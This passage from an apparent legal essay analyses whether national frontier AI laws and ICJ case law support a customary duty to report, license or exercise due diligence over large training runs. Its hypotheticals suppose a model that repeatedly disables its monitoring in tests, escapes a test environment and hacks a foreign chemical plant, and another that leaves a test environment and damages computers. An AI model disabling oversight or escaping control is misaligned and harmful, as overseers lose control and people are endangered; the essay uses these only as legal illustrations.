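However, the laws do not formally classify training runs as hazardous activities. States may name such activities in legislation that implements the duty of prevention, but the legislatures did not present these laws as implementing that duty. The legislatures' findings also cannot establish whether the harm comes from the physical consequences of a training run or from what someone later does with the model. The laws therefore provide evidence for claim (b) about the gravity of the risk, but little about the physical criterion, where the claim is weakest.

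The laws support claim (a) much less, because they are evidence of state practice only for a duty to collect information from developers. Since that practice is a small burden on states, supporters of the claim cannot infer from it that states believe they are legally bound to follow it (*opinio juris*).

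## The view that the rules are domestic policy without a sense of legal obligation

Frontier AI rules place too small a burden on states to support an inference of *opinio juris*, so a lawyer needs direct evidence of it. The opposing view is that no such evidence exists, that legislators regulated frontier AI to protect their own citizens, markets and security, and that they are as free to repeal the rules as they were to adopt them.

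The argument starts from the 2018 Conclusions, which caution that most legislation results from political choices, so a statute is most useful as evidence of *opinio juris* when its sponsors have linked it to customary law. A practice that states feel free to follow or ignore is a habit rather than customary law. According to the United Nations commentary, the clearest evidence is an express public statement on behalf of a state that customary law requires, permits or forbids a practice.

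The Conclusions do not bind states. According to the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, the General Assembly took note of them in December 2018 and brought them to states' attention. But the two-part test comes from judgments of the International Court of Justice, so a government could not avoid it by pointing out that the Conclusions are only guidance.

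### The official reasons for the laws

The EU's reasons are the easiest to check, because EU law requires legislators to state the reasons for a legal act in its recitals. The opening recitals of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern the internal market, safety and fundamental rights, and recital 8 adds the aim of making the EU a global leader in trustworthy AI.

The drafters mentioned international law where it influenced the Act. They wanted the rules for high-risk systems to fit the EU's trade commitments, and cited a World Trade Organization agreement when encouraging the recognition of foreign test results. They left out military AI partly because they considered public international law a more appropriate framework for it. They were most explicit in Recital 80, which notes that the EU and its members have signed the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities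 and are therefore "legally obliged" to protect disabled people from discrimination.

The AI Act's recitals on systemic risk, numbers 110 to 116, cite no international obligation. Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" that have identified a need to pay attention to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Under Recital 116, the AI Office should take such approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. But a government can follow an international approach because it is sensible or because common rules are convenient for trade. The drafters did cite an international obligation for disability, which makes its absence here more telling than if they had never mentioned international law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, again relies on the EU's power over the internal market.

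EU law requires the 27 member states to apply the AI Act, so their compliance does not count as 27 separate pieces of evidence. Under the 2018 Conclusions, a state does not accept a customary rule merely by complying with a treaty or with domestic law. The International Court of Justice discounted the boundaries drawn by parties to the 1958 Geneva Convention for a similar reason.

Biden presented cooperation with other countries as American leadership, and the Commerce Department justified its reporting system mainly by the needs of military supply. Trump's June 2026 order concerned cyberattacks on the United States. In each case, the stated purpose was to protect or strengthen the United States.

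The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) opens with 16 findings, none of which refers to an international obligation. The finding on incident reports, for instance, says that public authorities need prompt information about risks to public safety. The act mentions "international standards" several times. Large developers must describe their approach to incorporating these into their safety frameworks, and California's Department of Technology must consider the thresholds in them when it recommends new definitions. Companies and officials may draw on these standards, but the act does not describe them as law that binds the United States.

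The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), also supports this view. It describes the law as a way to boost innovation and protect public safety, with "commonsense guardrails" that help build public trust.

California's silence about international duties is weaker evidence than the EU's. The US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government, so a state legislature has little reason to present a bill as carrying out the country's international duties, whatever its members believe. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California, and copying a definition doesn't show what their legislators thought about international law. Sponsors' speeches and committee reports would be better places to look.

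### Laws that do involve international duties

By contrast, the laws at issue in the International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) dealt directly with the rights of foreign states. Italian courts had allowed people to sue Germany over crimes by its forces in the Second World War. Both governments accepted that international law, not mere courtesy, governed Germany's immunity, but they disagreed about whether that immunity covered deaths and injuries that a foreign army had caused in Italy.

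The Court looked for *opinio juris* in three kinds of statement: claims by states that they had a right to immunity, acknowledgments by states granting immunity that international law required it, and assertions by states in other cases of a right to exercise jurisdiction over foreign states. It added that states sometimes grant more immunity than the law requires, and that these grants are not evidence of the law because they lack the necessary *opinio juris*. Frontier AI laws may be similar, since a government can supervise its developers more strictly than international law requires.

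The parties referred the International Court of Justice to ten national statutes on immunity. Nine of them denied immunity for certain deaths, injuries and property damage in the state whose courts were hearing the case. Italy relied on seven of the nine, because the British and Singaporean acts excluded claims about foreign armed forces. That is more matching national legislation than exists on frontier AI, but Italy still lost. The Court noted that no court in the seven countries had ever had to apply its statute to foreign forces in an armed conflict.

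On *opinio juris*, the judges relied on positions that governments had taken and on national judgments which made clear that customary law required immunity. British courts had reached that conclusion about foreign forces stationed in the United Kingdom, and the Irish Supreme Court about foreign soldiers in Ireland without permission. The judges also gave weight to the near absence of contrary judgments and to their finding no state that had asserted the opposite. Supporters of claim (a), that a new custom requires states to notify or license large training runs, have no comparable set of judgments. California's suit against OpenAI, the most prominent case so far, relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

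Legislators sometimes state an international purpose when they regulate risky private activities. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 opens by stating that its licensing powers are meant to secure compliance with the country's international obligations. Those obligations come mainly from space treaties, so the act is poor evidence of custom. Still, its drafters expressed this purpose in one sentence, and the drafters of the AI laws could have done the same.

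Section 115 of the US Clean Air Act contains a duty to prevent harm abroad. If reports from an international agency give the Environmental Protection Agency reason to believe that American emissions endanger public health or welfare in another country, it must notify the governor of the state where the emissions originate. That state must then revise its pollution plan, and the affected country may appear at the public hearing. But the section benefits only countries that give the United States essentially the same rights, which makes it look more like a bargain than an acknowledgment of a duty owed to every country. *Opinio juris* is much harder to find in AI laws that do not mention foreigners if even a law written to protect them can lack it.

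### What the 2025 revocation shows

Trump's revocation of Biden's order suggests that the US government did not believe international law required it to collect reports on large training runs. If it had, it would probably have replaced the reporting requirement or explained why the law allowed it to stop. Trump did neither, and said instead that the order hindered innovation and that regulation was too heavy.

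The missing explanation matters because states usually defend themselves when they depart from a rule they accept. In a passage that the United Nations commentary quotes, the International Court of Justice observed that a state confirms a recognised rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, whether or not the exception applies. A claim that existing cybersecurity law already met America's obligations would have been a defence of this kind. The Trump administration offered none, which suggests that it did not think it had an obligation.

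Even critics of the revocation have mostly treated it as a policy mistake. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance*, by the American law professors Martin and Kelly, argues that the administration greatly increased the danger from artificial general intelligence. As the paper describes it, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents the revocation as part of a programme of deregulation and seeks the repeal of other federal and state rules that hinder AI development. The paper invokes the precautionary principle as a reason for states to build new international institutions. Its main proposal is a narrow, binding treaty on the conditions in which companies develop the most advanced models, with reporting and verification. It does not accuse the United States of breaking an existing duty to supervise training runs.

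The revocation is weak evidence that the United States considered the duty and denied that it exists. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda in the same document, and a president who revokes measures in bulk has probably not formed a legal opinion on each one. This makes little difference to claim (a), because its supporters have to show that states believe the duty exists, and an indifferent state doesn't hold that belief.

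The revocation is also not evidence that the United States rejects the general duty to prevent cross-border harm. Due diligence leaves states a wide choice of means, so a government can drop one reporting system without denying that it must take care. Biden had not described his order as an international obligation either, so revoking it removed an example of state practice but no *opinio juris*.

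No foreign government appears to have protested the revocation, although other governments certainly knew about it and have had almost two years to react. Under the 2018 Conclusions, however, their silence counts only if the circumstances called for a reaction, as they may when a practice harms a state's own rights or interests. Companies had sent their reports confidentially to the Commerce Department, and no foreign government was entitled to see them. When the reports stopped, states such as Canada and Japan lost nothing that they could cite in a protest. Their silence is therefore only weak support for the view that no duty exists. It would be much stronger support if the United States had previously shared the reports with its allies and then stopped.

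### What governments tell each other about AI risk

At international meetings, governments have been more open about the dangers of AI than about any legal duty to control them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. They agreed that many of the risks are inherently international and best addressed through cooperation.

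The Bletchley Declaration is strong evidence of what governments knew in 2023, but much weaker evidence of *opinio juris*. The signatories placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of powerful systems, and accepted that national approaches could differ with each country's circumstances and legal framework. They did not say that international law already required any of them to supervise a training run.

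The General Assembly then adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages states to promote testing and risk reduction before AI systems are deployed. Its firmest legal language is that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. It therefore treats AI as subject to existing international law, which supports the argument that old rules can cover new technology. But it does not mention a duty to protect other states from dangerous training runs, and a General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself.

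Many other international texts on AI are voluntary. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* surveys them, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which more than 40 countries have endorsed, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. An OECD database lists over 900 national AI policies in more than 80 countries. These numbers are evidence of widespread concern but not of a shared legal conviction, because governments that choose a non-binding text normally mean to keep their freedom of action. Pasqua also describes American and Chinese AI rules as reflecting mainly national priorities.

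The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Its parties must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also, as appropriate, exchange information about AI's significant effects on these interests. The convention is the clearest official statement so far that law requires governments to act on AI risk.

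However, the convention contains no duty to notify or license large training runs, and its duties bind the parties because they agreed to them. A treaty can codify an existing custom or lead to a new one, but the United Nations commentary warns that similar provisions in several treaties could equally show that no general rule exists, since states often conclude treaties to fill a gap in the law. Pasqua traces the convention to years of consultations and non-binding preparatory work, so it looks more like new law than a codification of existing custom.

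The United States has since openly opposed international control of AI. According to Martin and Kelly, the Action Plan criticised the "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct promoted by international organisations such as the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI.

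Kratsios was objecting to international institutions. A government can refuse to let the UN supervise its companies and still accept that it must stop them from harming other countries, just as states must control pollution that crosses their borders even when no international body inspects them. His statement still makes claim (a) harder to defend. According to the commentary on the 2018 Conclusions, a state's statements can cancel the effect of practice that would otherwise support a rule. A state that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to acknowledge a new global duty to notify or license training runs.

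Despite a lack of American enthusiasm, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue is a forum for discussing cooperation and exchanging experience, and it cannot adopt binding rules. Its value as evidence depends on what individual delegations say about existing law, because statements in multilateral debates are a recognised form of evidence of *opinio juris*. A call for new rules is not such evidence, and it usually implies that existing law does not yet require the proposed measure.

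### Replies to the domestic-policy view

Defenders of a customary duty can answer that a law's silence about international obligations proves little, because a legislature cites the domestic power it needs to pass the law and seldom mentions anything else. They can add that the United Nations commentary rules out *opinio juris* only where states act *solely* for reasons such as convenience or political expediency. A government that regulates AI to protect its own citizens could also believe that it has a legal duty of care to neighbouring states.

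This is a fair reply to the claim that the laws disprove a duty, but it does not help to prove one. Although the 2018 Conclusions do not set a general burden of proof, the Court in the Asylum case required Colombia to prove the custom it relied on, and a state relying on claim (a) should expect the same. Beliefs that officials may hold but none has expressed would not be enough.

A second reply is that *opinio juris* often develops after the practice. National laws on environmental impact assessment came decades before the International Court of Justice recognised an international duty. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast, and other governments made similar claims. In the *North Sea* cases, the Court regarded his proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. Pasqua notes that voluntary principles on AI have already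 influenced binding laws, including the AI Act.

The history is right, but it supports only a prediction about future law. Truman also announced a right against other states, which they could accept or contest. When California requires a company to publish a safety plan, it makes no claim on other countries, so they have nothing to accept or contest. For AI laws to develop as the law of the continental shelf did, governments would have to start invoking them against each other, for example by protesting when a state allowed an unsupervised training run.

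The most important reply is that claim (b), which places training runs under the existing duty of prevention, may not need new *opinio juris*, because states have already accepted the general duty. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to the laws of war in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. States had developed most of those rules before nuclear weapons existed, but the court held that they applied to the new weapons without requiring separate *opinio juris* for them.

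*Jurisdictional Immunities* indicates how this kind of deduction from a general rule, which the 2018 Conclusions allow only with caution, might work in a dispute. Germany and Italy agreed on the general rule of immunity, and Italy lost because state practice did not support the exception it wanted. A state that accepted the duty of prevention but wanted to exempt AI would be in a similar position. It would have to show that states accept the exemption, and pointing out that no AI statute mentions international law would not be enough. This argument applies, however, only once someone has shown that training runs carry a risk of significant harm abroad through their physical consequences.

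## The view that the rules show what a careful state knows and does

Claim (c) is that national AI laws show what due diligence requires. If a court accepted claim (b), that the existing duty of prevention covers some training runs because their physical consequences risk significant harm abroad, it would then have to decide whether a particular government had taken proper care. National AI laws could help it decide, because they are evidence of what governments knew about the danger and what they could do about it.

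Laws are good evidence of what a state knew because they are public and dated. Biden's order of October 2023 named biological weapons and loss of human control, so the US government could hardly argue that it learned of these dangers later. Laws already in operation are also evidence of what is practicable. The Commerce Department identified companies planning large training runs and surveyed them in January 2024, so it would be hard for a comparable government to claim that such companies cannot be found. Measures that have not started, such as the audits Illinois will require from 2028, are much weaker evidence of what is practicable.

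Judges have treated a government's monitoring as evidence of what it knew. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and nobody could prove who laid them. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, partly because it watched the channel so closely. A government that monitors its AI developers is in a similar position, although a regulator that receives a form every few months sees much less than a coastal lookout.

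### Pulp Mills and national standards

The Pulp Mills case concerned a mill that the company Botnia had built at Fray Bentos, Uruguay, on a river that forms the border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, required both countries to prevent pollution. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise private operators, for example by monitoring what they do. If a state fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its own regulations on a company, it can be responsible to the other state.

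The Court also treated environmental impact assessment as a legal requirement for industrial projects with a cross-border risk, because the practice had "gained so much acceptance among States". It reached this conclusion while interpreting the 1975 treaty in light of later developments in the law. It did not review the practice and *opinio juris* of individual states, so the passage gives little guidance on how much acceptance is enough.

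Each state decides under its national law what the assessment of a project must cover, based on the project's nature, size and likely effects. The assessment must come before the project begins, and monitoring must continue afterwards where necessary. If this approach were applied to AI, the EU and California could require different assessments without either being wrong.

The Court also used national law to assess some of the mill's discharges. Neither the two countries' joint river commission nor Argentina had set a limit for phosphorus, so the Court applied Uruguay's limit of 5 milligrams per litre of wastewater. The mill's discharges averaged 0.59 in 2008. The river exceeded Uruguay's separate water-quality standard, but the mill added only about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year, and the Court found no breach. In January 2008, one reading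 for a group of chlorinated pollutants reached 13 milligrams per litre, above the permitted 6. The Court would not find a breach without convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

The International Court of Justice judged the mill's technology against a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making paper, although neither country is in Europe. Both sides had treated the document as the industry standard, and Uruguay had made compliance with it a condition of the mill's permit. A claimant in an AI dispute could try to use the EU's Code of Practice in the same way, since several leading developers have signed it. The argument would be much stronger if the government it was suing had also adopted the Code.

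These findings depended heavily on the 1975 treaty, which required both countries to adopt national rules and so made those rules part of the test. Under the general duty of prevention, a court could treat a national standard as evidence of reasonable care but would not have to apply that standard.

### The road along the San Juan River

Five years later, the International Court of Justice (2015) decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, on the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that the reasoning in Pulp Mills applies to any proposed activity, industrial or not, that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Computing therefore cannot be left out on the ground that it is not industrial.

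The judgment also set out the order of a state's duties. Before the activity begins, the state must find out whether it carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other country in good faith, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

Nicaragua had dredged part of the river, and Costa Rica feared that this would reduce the flow of its Colorado River. Experts on both sides agreed that the effect would not be significant. Nicaragua therefore had no duty to carry out an impact assessment or to notify Costa Rica. A government could use the same defence for an AI training run if it had looked into the risk and found none.

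Costa Rica had built a road nearly 160 kilometres long, 108 kilometres of it along the river. About half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, so soil from the works could easily wash into Nicaraguan waters. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. The Court held that Costa Rica's main study came too late, because it dated from November 2013, about three years into construction, and covered damage that the road had already done.

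Costa Rica also relied on an emergency exemption in its own law. The Court answered that national law may determine what an assessment contains, but not whether international law requires one. The same reasoning would apply to exemptions in AI laws. For example, California does not require a developer with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a safety framework. If such a company's training run carried the relevant risk, the United States would still owe other countries due diligence over the run.

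The Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's impact, although Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused it significant harm. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, writes that no judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking side of prevention without material harm. That is true of the central duty to prevent harm, but the road case shows that a breach of the duty to assess does not require such harm. If large training runs carry a risk of significant harm abroad, a government that never assesses their effects there could be in breach before any harm occurs.

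### Due diligence in the 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they are strong evidence of how the Court would decide a dispute. The Court applied the duty of prevention to the climate, where the harm comes from the combined emissions of many countries. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another.

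Under the opinion, a careful state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, and it must be vigilant in making the system work. It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. If technology to reduce the risk is readily available, the state should use it, though cost matters. It must also take account of international standards, including non-binding ones. The voluntary texts on AI could therefore help to define proper care, even though they are poor evidence of *opinio juris*.

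Like the International Law Commission, the Court expects more of richer states, and it added that the standard rises as a state's economy develops. A state may not be at fault if it cannot obtain or act on the relevant science, for example because it lacks resources. The Court also accepted that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. Druzin and colleagues base their precautionary argument on the same proposition.

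Private companies carry out most of the largest AI training runs. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate these companies, so a claimant does not have to show that a company acted on the state's behalf. The claimant also does not have to prove damage to establish a breach. It needs to prove causation only if it wants reparation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its injury.

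The opinion supports a weaker standard of care for AI than for the climate. The International Court of Justice called the climate standard stringent because the risk was "indisputably established", and it relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. No scientific body has comparable authority on AI, and experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. A court would have good reason to expect governments to investigate large training runs, but less reason to specify what they must do next.

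### A model trained in one state and a disaster in another

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both the EU and the California thresholds. In internal tests, the model repeatedly disables its monitoring. Months later, the model escapes from a test environment, breaks into the control system of a chemical plant in another country and causes a gas leak that kills 60 people. The victims' government sues the state where the company trained the model. Assume that the court has jurisdiction and accepts that the leak was a physical consequence of the training run, which a real defendant would certainly contest. Assume also that the defendant is a rich country with capable institutions.

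State A has a law that requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but its regulator has never checked whether anyone complies. The law is evidence that State A recognised the danger and had the power to demand information. Under Pulp Mills, its failure to enforce the law could itself be the breach. One missed report would probably not be enough, since the Court did not find a breach on the basis of a single high reading at the mill. The victims' government would have a stronger case if it showed that the regulator ignored a warning or went years without an inspection.

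State A could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that the model would have escaped even if the regulator had done its job, but that argument could save it from paying compensation. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the Court held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. But the Court awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbian action would have averted it.

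State B had the same law but repealed it a year before the disaster and put nothing in its place. The repeal alone would not be a breach, since states may choose their own means of prevention. But State B still has the knowledge it gained while the law was in force, and the reports in its files may be the best evidence against it. State B might have a good defence if officials had repealed the law because they found the reports useless, and had started testing models directly. If they had said only that the law slowed innovation, State B would struggle to show that it had weighed the danger to other countries at all.

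The United States only partly resembles State B, because a court would also consider its voluntary testing framework, its use of export controls and California's reporting law.

State C never had an AI law, so the victims' government would rely instead on what a well-informed government should have known. Foreign laws and published accounts of incidents would help prove this, as would the Bletchley Declaration if State C had signed it. Foreign laws and the US Commerce Department's low estimate of its survey's burden would also suggest that reporting was manageable.

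State C's best reply is that its conduct was normal, because most governments had no such law either. This is a serious argument while only a few governments regulate frontier AI, but it would weaken as more did. A poor country that hosted a foreign company's data centre would have a better defence, based on its limited capacity. The International Law Commission quotes the Rio Declaration's warning that one country's environmental standards may be inappropriate for another and impose unwarranted costs, particularly on developing countries.

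The case against State B is probably the strongest. Its own files prove that it knew of the danger and that reporting was practicable, and it had no measure in force when the model escaped. State A's knowledge is just as easy to prove, but it had at least created a system it could have used. State C did the least, but a court would have to infer more about what it should have known. Any of the three might also argue that the plant's poor security contributed to the deaths, but another cause would not by itself free a state from having to make reparation.

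### Objections to using national laws as evidence

If a state's own laws can be used to prove that it foresaw a disaster, a cautious government may decide not to legislate, or may leave frank descriptions of the danger out of its bills. This would gain the government little, as the example of State C shows, because a court would still judge the state by what it should have known.

Legislation can also protect a state. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay's phosphorus limit helped its case because the mill's discharges were far below it. A state with stricter laws than its neighbours would also not automatically be liable whenever someone violated those laws. In the 1989 ELSI case between the United States and Italy, the Court observed that conduct which is unlawful under national law may be entirely lawful under a treaty. States still have some reason not to legislate, because it is easier to prove what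 a government wrote down than what it ought to have realised. A court could reduce this problem by giving states credit for laws they enforce in good faith.

A harder objection to answer is that a state can foresee harm at home without foreseeing harm abroad. California's legislators wrote about risks to public safety without saying which public they meant, and the EU's definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market. In the San Juan case, anyone with a map could see that soil from the riverside road might reach Nicaragua, but the location of a training run does not show which other states it might harm.

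*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that cross-border harm is inherent in AI supply chains, because companies develop, train and deploy systems across several countries. It gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, part of the cause lies abroad. This shows how easily AI harm can cross a border, but bad medical advice falls far short of the disasters that legislators had in mind when they wrote the frontier AI laws.

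The dangers named in those laws provide a better answer. A government that foresees an engineered virus, or a program that copies itself between computers, has no reason to expect either to stop at its border. The objection is weakest against the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, who accepted that many of the risks are international. It is stronger for accidents at the site where a company has installed a system, such as an explosion at a factory that uses AI to control its machinery.

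A lawyer could also object that the Court's rulings on impact assessment all concern the environment. Recent work on the duty of prevention has mostly stayed within that field. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by an association of leading international lawyers, describes due diligence in much the same terms as the Court, but it covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Sulyok applies the duty to solar geoengineering, proposed technologies that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She notes that lawyers have not settled whether research requires the same care as deployment. A similar question would arise about training an AI model and releasing it. Geoengineering is still closer than AI to the Court's environmental cases,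 since it would act directly on the atmosphere.

The basic duty, however, is older and wider than environmental law. The Alabama arbitration concerned warships and the Corfu Channel case concerned mines, and in Pulp Mills the Court traced the principle of prevention back to Corfu Channel. The Prevention Articles cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. A court could therefore apply the general obligation of care to an AI disaster without much difficulty. It would have more trouble with the duty to carry out an impact assessment, because the Court based that duty on states' practice on environmental risks, and states have no similar practice for software.

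### General principles of law

AI laws might also influence international law through general principles of law, which do not require *opinio juris*. The Court's Statute lists these principles as a source alongside treaties and custom, and some of them come from rules that national legal systems share. In Corfu Channel, for example, the Court accepted indirect evidence of what Albania knew and observed that all systems of law admit such evidence.

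The International Law Commission has debated since 2019 how to identify general principles of law. Under the Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a principle exists only if the community of nations recognises it. The text distinguishes principles derived from national legal systems from those that may form within the international system. In May 2025, Oyarzábal presented the drafting committee's 12 conclusions and recommended that the full Commission adopt them (Oyarzábal, *General principles of law*, 2025). The Commission postponed adoption to its 2026 session because its shortened 2025 session left no time to prepare the commentaries.

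The version the Commission adopted on first reading in 2023 sets a two-part test for principles from national law. A principle must be common to the various legal systems of the world, which requires a wide comparison across regions and legal traditions. It must also be compatible with the international legal system, so that it can operate between states.

The frontier AI laws of the EU and three American states are far too few to establish a general practice among states, especially since the American states copied most of their definitions from one another. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice could point to more than 100 states with a right to a healthy environment in their constitutions or legislation, and it still did not rely on national law alone. It could also cite a General Assembly resolution recognising that right, which passed by 161 votes to none, with eight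 abstentions.

The second part would be a problem even if many more countries passed similar laws. A company's duty to notify its regulator has no obvious equivalent between states, because states have no regulator above them. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would make a strange principle of law, because it is an administrative detail that officials expect to revise. Many more legal systems would support the broader idea that anyone who runs a dangerous activity must take precautions, but that idea would add little to the duty of prevention that states already accept.

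## Whether the rules govern training and protect people abroad

The Prevention Articles concern activities that may harm other countries. A national AI law is therefore better evidence of how a state regards large training runs if it governs the training itself, because a law that first applies when a model is released may reflect only ordinary concern about product safety. A government also comes closer to acknowledging a duty to other states if it considers harm to foreigners and not only harm at home.

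### One model from planning to incident

Suppose a Californian company with revenue above $500 million plans to train a model with two trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens of data. By the common estimate, training will take 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both the EU and the American thresholds. Training will last about 70 days on 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

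The company completes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and trains the model from 1 March to 10 May. Its engineers start using the model in June. In August, the model leaves a test environment and damages another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The company releases the model in California, New York and Europe in October. The table shows the duties at each stage, assuming Trump had not revoked Biden's order.

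| Stage | EU AI Act | Biden's order | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notify the European Commission | Report the planned run to the Commerce Department | None | File a disclosure statement before developing a model in New York |
| Training | Assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model, on the Commission's reading | Report on security and test results | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same as California |
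| Internal use | Same as for training, but lawyers dispute when the Act applies | Report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Send summaries of catastrophic risk, usually every three months | Same as California |
| Release | Send a safety report to the AI Office, under the voluntary Code | None | Publish a transparency report | Same as California |
| Incident | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | None | Report within 15 days if the incident is on the statutory list | Report within 72 hours if the incident is on the statutory list |

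The company has to notify the European Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training starts, because it already knows the model will pass the threshold and plans to release it in Europe. Biden's order would also have required a report at this stage. All the order's duties depended on developing or holding a model rather than releasing it, so it came closer than the other three to regulating training.

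California's officials may hear nothing about the model until the summer, when the company sends its next summary of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The public transparency report is therefore not due until October. Both states also expect the company to review its risk assessments before it releases the model or uses it "extensively" itself, but neither defines "extensively". The company could describe two months of heavy use by its engineers as further testing.

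New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the company trains and tests this model entirely in California, the law may not apply to it until October, although the company has probably already filed a disclosure statement because of its earlier models.

Because nobody was hurt in the August incident, the company probably does not have to report it to either state. In Europe it may count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but only if the AI Act applies to a model still in testing.

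### What the compute threshold does

None of these rules forbids a company from crossing a compute threshold. Suppose the company deletes the model on 11 May, before its engineers start using it. Biden's order would still have required reports on the training run. SB 53 would still have required the company to have a safety framework and follow it during training, but not to publish a transparency report. The European Commission would have received the company's notice in February, and any further duties would depend on how far the EU AI Act's research exemption extends.

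The threshold in Biden's order therefore regulated training in a limited sense, because developers had to report the training run itself. In California and New York, the threshold mainly identifies which developers must plan for risks and disclose more information when they use or release a model.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that American states have begun to supervise training. It notes that California counts the compute used in retraining and that Illinois's law names development as a trigger. But it concedes that the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment, and that the states control training only indirectly, through internal-use assessments and audits. The concession is more convincing than the argument, because counting the compute used for fine-tuning helps to decide whether a law covers a model but does not regulate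 how the developer fine-tunes it.

The closest thing to a limit on training is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to proceed with a model's development only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A company that followed this commitment might have to stop a training run partway through. However, the company judges the risks itself, so no official authorization is involved.

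### The EU exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers disagree about how these provisions fit with duties that seem to start much earlier.

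On Huxiu's reading, almost nothing in the chapter on general-purpose models applies before release, because until then there is no regulated model or regulated company. This reading combines three definitions: a model in pre-market research is not a general-purpose model, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

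The AI Office's powers also fit this reading. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but these measures achieve little if the model was never on that market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and says lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

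The European Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The best support for this is in the Act itself, since Article 52 requires notice as soon as a developer knows that a model will meet the condition, and Article 55 covers risks from development. If the exemption covered everything before release, both provisions would have little effect on a new model.

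That argument works for a model the company intends to release in Europe. It is weaker for one the company builds only for its own research, because the European Commission describes the notification duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market".

Internal use may bring such a model under the Act by another route. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. Much internal use could qualify, because companies usually connect internal models to tools and servers, which makes the models part of a system. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

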